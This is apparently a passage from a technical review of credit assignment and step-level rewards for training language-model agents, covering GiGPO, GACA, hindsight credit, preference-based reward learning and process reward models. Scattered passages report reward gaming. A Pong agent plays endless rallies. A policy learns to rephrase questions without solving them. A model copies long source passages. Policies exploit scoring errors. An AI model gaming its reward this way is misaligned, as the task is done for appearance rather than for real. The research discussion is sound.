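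$$A^S_t = \frac{g_t - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

Here $g_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps with that observation. GiGPO adds a fixed multiple of this to the advantage of the whole attempt.

Suppose four attempts reach the same kitchen. Two open the fridge and both succeed, while the other two open a cupboard and only one succeeds. Without a discount, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, so opening the fridge averages +0.58 and opening the cupboard averages −0.58. Earlier steps don't directly affect the comparison.

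Earlier events can still affect the comparison indirectly, because identical observations may follow different histories. An agent at a locked door may or may not have the key in its bag. If agents with the key tend to try the door and agents without it tend to walk away, trying the door will look better than it is for an agent without the key. The method also has nothing to compare when a situation occurs only once.

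GACA, the method that paper introduces, varies how much weight each step gives to the two kinds of credit. It measures how surprising the agent's response was by its own probabilities, as the average negative log probability per token. Dividing this by the average for the whole attempt gives a score $c_t$. The credit from repeated states gets a weight of

$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

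and the credit from the whole attempt gets the rest. The reasoning is that a surprising response often marks a point where the agent could have acted differently. The researchers checked this with 32 pairs of decisions. When the agent responded twice to the same situation, it chose two different actions 17.9% of the time at the higher-scoring decision of each pair and 10.4% at the lower-scoring one.

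The table gives GACA's success rates for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld's household tasks and in the WebShop simulation, with the baselines that the paper quotes from earlier work:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

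These gaps exaggerate the effect of better credit. When the researchers trained the smaller model on ALFWorld in their own set-up with only whole-attempt credit, which is close to GRPO, it reached 85.9%, 13 points above the quoted GRPO figure. More than half of the 24-point gap therefore comes from other differences, such as longer training. Using only the credit from repeated states gave 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture gave 93.1%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered GACA's result to 88.5%, which suggests that how the weights are assigned to steps matters. The ALFWorld figures for GACA come from one trained model per size, at the checkpoint that scored best, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

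### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed another approach in 2019, hindsight credit assignment, which works backwards from the outcome. It compares how often the agent takes an action in attempts that succeed with how often it takes that action overall:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)}$$

At the third choice in the ten-choice task, the agent takes the right option in half of all attempts but in 90% of the successful ones, so the ratio is 1.8. The ratio is 0.2 for the wrong option and 1 for every option at the other choices.

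The top of the fraction is hard to estimate for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible actions. The original method trains a second model for it. A later one, HCAPO, runs the language model again with the outcome included in its input. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid both with Bayes' rule. If $\Phi(s)$ is the chance of success from state $s$, and action $a$ always leads to the same next state $s'$, then

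$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a change from one state to the next, $\log\Phi(s') - \log\Phi(s)$. The right third option raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of log 1.8, or +0.59. The wrong one gives −1.61. Under these assumptions, hindsight credit measures the ordinary change in success probability on a log scale, so a rise from 1% to 2% gets as much credit as a rise from 50% to 100%.

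GraphHCA estimates $\Phi$ from the attempts the agent has already made. It merges identical states from a group of eight attempts into one graph and sets $\Phi$ to 1 at the goal and 0 at failure. Every other state gets 0.95 times the average $\Phi$ of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each one followed. The factor of 0.95 makes long detours less valuable. A step in a failed attempt can earn positive credit if it led to a state from which other attempts succeeded. The whole procedure took about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, or 0.062% of the total time.

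As a final step, GraphHCA standardises the credits of all steps that leave the same state, as GiGPO does, and this removes much of the logarithm's effect. If half of those steps lead to one state and half to another, the credits become +1 and −1, whether the chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. The logarithm makes a difference only when the steps lead to at least three different states. Standardising can also turn a tiny difference, which may be just noise, into a large credit.

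Zhu and colleagues report these success rates, averaged over three random seeds. GraphGPO scores a step by how much it shortens the shortest route to the goal that any attempt in the group found:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
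| GraphGPO | 91.0% | 94.1% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

On ALFWorld, GiGPO, which already compares steps from shared states, accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. GraphHCA adds another 3 to 6 points. On WebShop, GraphHCA is level with GraphGPO for the smaller model and only 0.4 points ahead for the larger one. Replacing the average over next states with the best next state lowered the ALFWorld result from 95.7% to 90.1%. This drop makes sense because a short route to the goal may have worked only once, by luck.

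### When situations are similar but not identical

An agent that searches the web rarely sees exactly the same results after the same question, so *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) matches turns that are similar, such as two searches that return largely the same documents. It also lets the agent identify the turns that mattered. When its record of the task grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence.

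The agent could cite everything, so the method checks its citations against the other attempts at the same question. In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit, but it gets none if any failed attempt cites a matching turn. If no failed attempt does and at least two successful ones do, the extra credit is larger. In a failed attempt, a cited turn can get extra blame if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn.

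On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, Self-Credit raised accuracy over the untrained models by 37.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 36.2 points at 32 billion. The baselines included GRPO, GiGPO and two methods that shorten the agent's record during training. Self-Credit beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points at the smaller size and 5.6 at the larger, but the test set has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also beat the strongest baselines by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two other research benchmarks.

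### Restoring the real state

Methods that compare existing attempts depend on different attempts happening to reach the same point. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent repeat the task from points it has already reached. The agent makes several short starts, then several continuations from each different point where they ended. A start earns credit according to how often its continuations succeed compared with the average over all starts, and a continuation according to how it did compared with others from the same point. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 90.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop, against quoted figures of 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. Training also used successful example solutions, starting near their ends and moving gradually back, so better credit may explain only part of the gain.

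Returning to an earlier point is harder for an agent than for a model solving a mathematics problem, because the designer has to restore the computer as well as the text. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file at turn 3 and fails at turn 20. If the designer restores only the text from before turn 3, the file is still missing. Every continuation may then fail, whatever the agent does at turn 3, and deleting the file will seem to have done no harm.

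Zhang distinguishes between having the language model re-read the text, resuming its exact internal state, and restoring the environment. Even in text-only tasks, re-reading can give slightly different results from resuming. He recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ. If the designer restores everything that affects the outcome and keeps the later policy and the scoring the same, the average difference in score between two actions is an unbiased estimate of their relative effect.

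In his example of the operator and the hidden warning light, the logs can't even show whether pressing button 1 instead of button 0 helps or hurts. Re-running the task from the text alone might not settle it either. Suppose the light was on in the original attempt but is always off after a restart. If button 1 always works and button 0 works only when the light is off, the operator had to press button 1 in the original attempt. But both buttons work after the restart, so button 1 gets no credit. If instead button 0 always works and button 1 works only when the light is on, either button would have worked originally, but button 1 fails after the restart and gets blamed.

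An agent's own attempts are safer evidence than another operator's logs because the agent's choices can depend only on the text it has seen. If two attempts have exactly the same text, a hidden light can't have influenced which button the agent pressed. GiGPO matches attempts on the latest observation alone, so earlier text may have revealed the light and affected the choice.

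## Learning step rewards from human preferences

Repeating a task from an earlier point only helps if something can score the result. A backflip has no ready-made score, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They watched pairs of short clips of the robot, picked the better clip in each pair, and trained a network to infer a reward for every step from their choices. The robot learned to flip and land upright repeatedly after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

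### From a comparison to a reward for each step

The network gives each step a reward $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$. Adding these up over the first clip gives $S_1$, and adding them up over the second gives $S_2$. The difference between the sums sets the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like Elo ratings in chess. If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes answer even easy comparisons carelessly.

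One comparison can't show which step made a clip better. If the first clip consists of steps A, B and C, step rewards of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) explain the choice equally well because both add up to 3. If A appears in another clip with two steps worth 0, the first set of rewards gives that clip an 88% chance of being preferred to a clip worth 1, while the second gives it 50%. About ten such comparisons would usually show which set fits better. But if A always appears with B and C, any division of the 3 fits equally well. The network therefore learns where reward belongs only from variation across many clips, much as the least-squares fit in return decomposition learns it from variation across episodes.

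Shorter clips leave fewer steps to divide the credit among, but they are harder to judge. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that the network learned much more from comparing two clips than from comparing two single frames, although it learned less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what they were looking at. The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds.

### When the learned reward beat the true one

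To measure how well this works, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also tried a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

Agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all the robot tasks. The games were harder. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained with human comparisons never got past the first level. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

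In some cases the learned reward worked better than the true one. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent beat one that used the same algorithm with the game's own score. Human judges were also significantly better than synthetic ones at teaching a four-legged robot to move, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips where it stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful.

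The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the network learned only from early clips of Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless rallies. Bahrpeyma distinguishes between rewards added to the task's own reward and rewards that replace it. The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the first kind, and so did not apply to this agent, whose only reward was the learned one.

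### Do people judge reward or regret?

The judges in Enduro favoured progress that had not yet earned anything, which is hard to explain if people simply add up the reward within a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

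$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $A^*$ is the advantage when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's summed reward with its summed advantage. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts no preference. The first clip has a regret (negative summed advantage) of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

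This difference matters for credit assignment. A clip that shows only the third choice in the ten-choice task contains no reward, whichever option the agent takes. A person who judges by regret still prefers the right option, because the wrong one lowers the best possible chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1. The person has in effect identified which choice mattered, so the network can learn this without waiting for the end of the episode. This depends on the person understanding the task, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption becomes less realistic when people have little expertise.

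Judgements of reward can also fail to reveal the best policy. Suppose an agent can take a certain 0 or gamble, with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is better only if the win is worth more than 10. A judge who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks the win first, the certain 0 second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so no number of these comparisons would show whether to gamble. A judge who prefers the clip with less regret chooses the gamble, won or lost, if the win is worth 11, and the certain 0 if it is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies. Comparisons based on reward don't always do so, though random variation in people's choices can help by showing how large the differences in reward are.

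The researchers tested both models on people with a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van before they compared clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average negative log probability of the choices, where lower is better, was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These values correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual choices. The regret model therefore describes these people's preferences better, but neither model predicts them well.

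With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The test covered one small map, and participants knew the true rewards, which probably made regret easier to judge. The regret model is also harder to fit, because every change to the candidate reward changes the optimal values. Contrastive preference learning, described in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), avoids this difficulty by learning a policy directly from the comparisons.

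### Using an advantage as a reward

Most researchers still fit the summed-reward model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) argues that if people judge regret instead, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, $A^*$. The two models use the same formula, except that one sums rewards and the other sums advantages, so the values that best explain such choices are advantages, even if researchers call them rewards.

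The mistake does little harm if the network learns $A^*$ exactly. Using $A^*$ as the reward is equivalent to shaping the true reward with $V^*$ as the potential, so the best policies stay the same and the best action in every state earns 0. The agent could also skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest learned score. The researchers tested an approximation of $A^*$ in 100 small grid worlds, fitting it to 100,000 synthetic comparisons based on regret. Q-learning learned faster from this approximation than from the true reward.

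This may help explain why the judges in Enduro were so useful. It can't explain why training on 1,400 synthetic comparisons worked better than training on the true reward in the robot tasks, because the synthetic judge compared summed rewards, not regret. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their network learned to reward behaviour that typically comes before high reward, which would also shorten the delay between an action and its reward.

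Using an approximate advantage as a reward can fail in tasks where the agent influences when the episode ends. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't determine this constant. But if each step on the way to a goal should have a reward of −1, adding 2 makes it +1, and the agent will avoid the goal. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, so this problem didn't affect their results.

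Knox and colleagues found that the problem depends on loops, meaning sequences of steps that return to the same state. If any loop has a positive total, the agent can earn more by repeating it forever, like the bicycle agent that rode in circles. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even when it should continue. They compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

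One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a reward of 0 for every further step. This gives the network a fixed reference point, and it moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0. All these comparisons were synthetic and followed the regret model, so the experiments assumed that people judge regret and did not test that assumption.

### Giving decisive moments more weight

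Both models count every step in a clip equally, but people may base their judgement on one striking moment. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) instead scores a clip with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, whose weights add up to 1, and puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip, including later steps. With step rewards of (3, 0, 0), equal weights give the clip a score of 1, while weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give it a score of 2.4.

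They compared their model with the standard one and with an LSTM that also reads the earlier steps but has no weights. All three learned from the same human comparisons, and the agents then trained on recorded data. The averages over four datasets for each type of task were:

| Task | True reward | Standard model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
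| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain over the standard model was large in the maze and small for the robot arm. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights, because Preference Transformer also uses a different kind of network from the other two.

The agent receives only the reward $\hat r_t$, not the weights, and the comparisons don't fully determine how to divide a step's importance between the two. A step that adds 1 to a clip's score might have a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 2, or a weight of 0.1 and a reward of 10. A model can therefore identify the decisive moment without giving the agent an especially large reward for it.

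### Sentence labels for language models

In standard preference training for language models, people compare two complete answers. Each answer is treated like a clip with one step and gets a single score, so there are no step rewards to add up. Designers can seek finer detail by using the inside of the reward model to divide a finished score, or they can ask people for that detail directly.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) first tested the effect of giving rewards earlier. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity scorer trained on human ratings. One version received a single reward at the end, and the other received a reward after each sentence based on the change in toxicity. As with RED's token rewards, splitting the score this way doesn't change how finished texts rank. The average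 toxicity of the worst of four texts per prompt fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the final reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. It also fell faster with sentence rewards, though the scorer had to run more often. This is fairly direct evidence that giving rewards earlier helped, even in texts of at most 48 tokens.

Their second experiment used new human labels on answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive parts of sentences, sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and answers with missing information. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. If an answer falsely claims that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature there, the first sentence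 gets a negative reward for accuracy and the second gets a positive one. A single score for the whole answer can't separate the two sentences.

Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers. The model trained on error labels made fewer errors of fact and relevance than one trained on overall preferences. When people judged overall quality on 200 questions, they had no preference on 90. They preferred the first model's answers on 61 and the second's on 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

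The gains in accuracy and relevance may come partly from error labels that were easier to learn from, as well as from better placement of the rewards. The reward model for missing information correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model predicting overall preferences. The three rewards also had to balance each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens because the model copied long passages from its sources.

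### Segments and tokens

Researchers have more recently tried to get similar detail from ordinary comparisons of whole answers. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that single tokens are a poor unit for this, because a token may be only a fragment of a word, such as "Brit" or "cod", whose contribution depends on what comes next. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) adds that people find it very hard to label preferences for single tokens, so token-level models usually depend on a second model to divide the credit or on labels from an AI system. For machine translation, *MT-RewardTree* (2025) describes token-level models as harder to obtain and use than models that score a whole translation.

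Yin and colleagues therefore divide answers into short segments. They start a new segment wherever a language model is very uncertain about the next token, because words within a phrase tend to be easier to predict than the start of a new one. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores replaces the clip's sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. During reinforcement learning, they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, which can number up to about 20. They report competitive gains over whole-answer and token-level rewards on three benchmarks of how well models respond to users' requests.

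Averaging brings back the problem of the undetermined constant. Adding 1 to every segment's score raises both answers' averages by 1, so comparing the answers can't reveal the change. But reinforcement learning adds up the segment rewards, and a language model controls how long its answer is. With the extra 1, an answer of 20 segments gains 20 and an answer of 10 segments gains 10, so the model would learn to write longer answers. Yin and colleagues subtract the typical reward for each position in an answer before training, mainly to keep training stable. This also sets the constant, so a segment of average quality earns about 0. But segments that score slightly above average still add up, so a long answer can earn more than a short one that people like just as much.

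## Training models to score steps of reasoning

Comparing two whole solutions to a mathematics problem shows which one is better, but not where the worse one went wrong. A process reward model is a network that scores every step of a solution. It takes the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and outputs a number, often the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model predicts only whether the final answer is correct.

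Designers use both kinds of model to pick the best of many finished solutions and to reward a language model while it trains. Good results in selection don't guarantee good results in training, because training, unlike selection, changes the solutions. The policy learns to write solutions that score higher, and may come to rely on errors in the scoring.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe the usual training method. Each label gives the position of the first wrong step, because after a mistake it is often unclear what counts as correct. If $c_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct, the predicted probability that the first mistake comes at step $j$ is

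$$P(j) = (1 - c_j)\prod_{t<j} c_t$$

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the labelled position of the first mistake. Suppose the model predicts probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 that each of three steps is correct, given that the earlier steps are correct. The chance that the first mistake is at step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, and the chance of no mistake is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%.

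Choosing among solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single score, and the method used can change which solution is chosen. Suppose one solution has 20 steps that each score 0.98, and another has one step that scores 0.7 and scores 1 on all the others. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.67 for the first solution and 0.70 for the second, which favors the second. Using the lowest step score instead gives 0.98 and 0.70, which favors the first.

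### Where the labels come from

People can label each step by hand. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes these labels as high-quality but slow and expensive to collect, particularly in mathematics, where annotators need expert knowledge. A cheaper method, which needs no annotators, samples continuations from each step, as VinePPO does, and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This method only works on problems with known answers.

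The third source is an AI judge, a language model instructed to mark steps. Its instructions must define a good step. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) requires a "good" step to be correct, easy to verify, consistent with earlier steps and reasonable to try, even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction. A correct step that only repeats earlier information is "OK". A step that takes great effort to verify counts as bad, so a judge following the rubric will sometimes mark down correct steps.

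### Human labels for school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Because they had so few step labels, the researchers initialized the process reward model with the outcome reward model's parameters, so its results don't come from step labels alone.

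They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one such solution, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still calculated the right number of masks.

The table gives both error rates for a 70-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate human-written solutions. In every row, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the stated method selected one:

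| Training after imitation | Selection | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| None | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| None | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| With outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| With process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Most of the improvement came from selection, and the two reward models did about equally well. The small differences in the last column mean little because the 3.5%, for example, would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough.

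Measuring errors when the model writes a single solution per problem isolates the effect of training. Imitation alone gave wrong answers to 41.1% of problems. Further training lowered this to 34.4% with the process reward model and 31.2% with the outcome reward model. Both policies learned by imitating selected solutions, not from step rewards in the usual sense. With the process reward model, the policy wrote 96 candidates for each step, the reward model picked one, and the policy later learned to imitate the solutions built this way. The outcome reward model picked whole solutions for imitation.

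One reason for the similar results is that the outcome reward model had learned to recognise wrong steps. It was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed with those labels only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the human step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to highly rated results.

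Rewarding right answers directly, without a reward model, left more errors in the model's reasoning. A model trained this way from a handful of examples gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time, nearly the same rate as the imitation model, but 19.8% of its correct answers contained a wrong step.

### Human labels for competition mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) used a harder benchmark, MATH, and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. They tested the reward models only on selecting solutions and did not train a policy. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, a process reward model built on GPT-4 selected a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for choosing the most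 common answer.

The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger than the process model's, PRM800K, whose annotators had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model rated highly. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model instead of people to label the same solutions for training smaller reward models. Models trained on step labels again selected solutions better at every amount of data. Labeling convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labeling solutions chosen at random.

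"Let's Verify Step by Step" also used the large model to label whole solutions as right or wrong, and training on these labels worked better than training on final-answer checks. Step labels therefore outperform final-answer labels partly because they catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and partly because they locate the mistake.

On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, the process reward model selected correct answers to 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, still says it is unknown how widely the results generalize. School-level science is also close to mathematics in form, so these exams are a limited test of generalization.

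### Math-Shepherd's automatic labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with sampled continuations. A language model finishes the solution eight times from the end of each step. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. A process reward model then learns to predict the labels, so it can score new steps without sampling continuations. The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained the reward model on the hard labels.

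Hard labels can mark incorrect steps as correct and correct steps as incorrect. If a step contains a mistake but the completer recovers from it 10% of the time, the step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step on a difficult problem, the step gets a negative label 66% of the time with eight continuations.

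Wang and colleagues compared the hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations, but accuracy fell as more were added. They attributed the fall to false positives. The 86% figure may be optimistic because the completer had trained on the same questions. Removing those questions from its training data made the labels markedly worse.

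They used the model both for selection and for training. In selection from 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter model, it got 47.0% of MATH problems right, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model. For training, they ran PPO with a reward at the end of every step. The table shows the accuracy of single answers, without any selection:

| Policy and test | Before PPO | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
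|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. Both sets of rewards came from learned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether step scores would also beat an exact check of the final answer, which GRPO usually relies on. The process reward model also became less useful as the policy improved. After PPO, it selected a correct solution for 41.1% of MATH problems, compared with 42.3% for taking the most common answer.

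### Correctness, chance of success and progress

The human labels and Math-Shepherd's labels measure different things. A human label mostly records whether the step is correct, and a soft label estimates the chance of eventual success from that point. The change in that chance is a third quantity, progress. The three can disagree, as in this invented solution to a problem that the model solves half of the time:

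| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | No | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Notices the slip and corrects it | Yes | 0.8 | +0.6 |

Scoring steps by correctness gives the restatement as much reward as the substitution. Scoring them by the chance of success gives the restatement 0.5 every time the model repeats it, although it achieves nothing. Only scoring by progress gives it zero. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in practice, a policy rewarded with a strong model's chance of success learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

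Progress is also a better guide than the chance of success alone when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. In one of their examples, a search guided only by the chance of success keeps a step that lowers that chance by 0.05, because the step started from a promising position, and discards a step from a worse position that raises it by 0.20. They therefore combine the two measures.

### Progress under a second policy

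A step's progress for the policy that took it is its advantage, which policy gradient methods already estimate. Supplying more accurate advantages reduces noise, as in VinePPO, but doesn't change the average direction of learning. Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress for a second policy $\mu$, the "prover", and credit each step with

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $Q^\pi$ is its chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the prover's progress and $\alpha$ sets the weight. If $\mu$ were the same as $\pi$, the two terms would differ only by a baseline, so the average update would be $1+\alpha$ times the usual one.

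The prover has to be able to tell the policy's steps apart. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one from almost nowhere, so both measure nearly zero progress. One way to get a suitable prover is to let the policy make $K$ attempts and keep the best. If the policy succeeds from a point with probability $Q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. The table shows how far apart it places two steps:

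| Policy's chance after each step | $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 30% and 60% | 0.30 | 0.21 | Almost 0 |

On hard problems, extra attempts bring out the difference between the steps, but on easier ones they hide it.

The formula also credits a step only with its own progress. If the algorithm added up all the progress rewards from a step to the end, the intermediate terms would cancel, as they do with a potential, leaving the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. On average, that would again only make the usual update larger. Counting only the step's own progress changes the direction of learning, and it could push the policy towards steps that help the prover but not the policy. The paper's theory reflects this risk, since the guaranteed improvement shrinks when the prover and the policy rank the policy's possible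 steps in opposite ways. This guarantee grows when the prover's progress varies more between those steps.

An experiment on a small artificial task confirmed that the prover's strength matters. The policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens and earned a reward only for the complete sequence. With a suitable prover, it learned the task perfectly in 350 iterations and was about ten times as sample-efficient as with the final reward alone. Much weaker or stronger provers helped little.

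The researchers trained a network to predict the prover's progress, then used its predictions as step rewards to train Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Compared with outcome rewards, the step rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 points and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although both soon became stronger than it, so their gains are unlikely to have come simply from imitating a better model.

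With search, the trained 2-billion-parameter policy also solved problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the original model had failed to solve in 256. Progress rewards can help exploration because a useful step earns credit even when the rest of the attempt fails. The sample-efficiency figure covers only reinforcement learning and excludes the additional continuations required to label steps for the progress network. When continuations were limited, spreading them over many different solutions worked better than estimating each step precisely.

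### Step rewards from probability ratios

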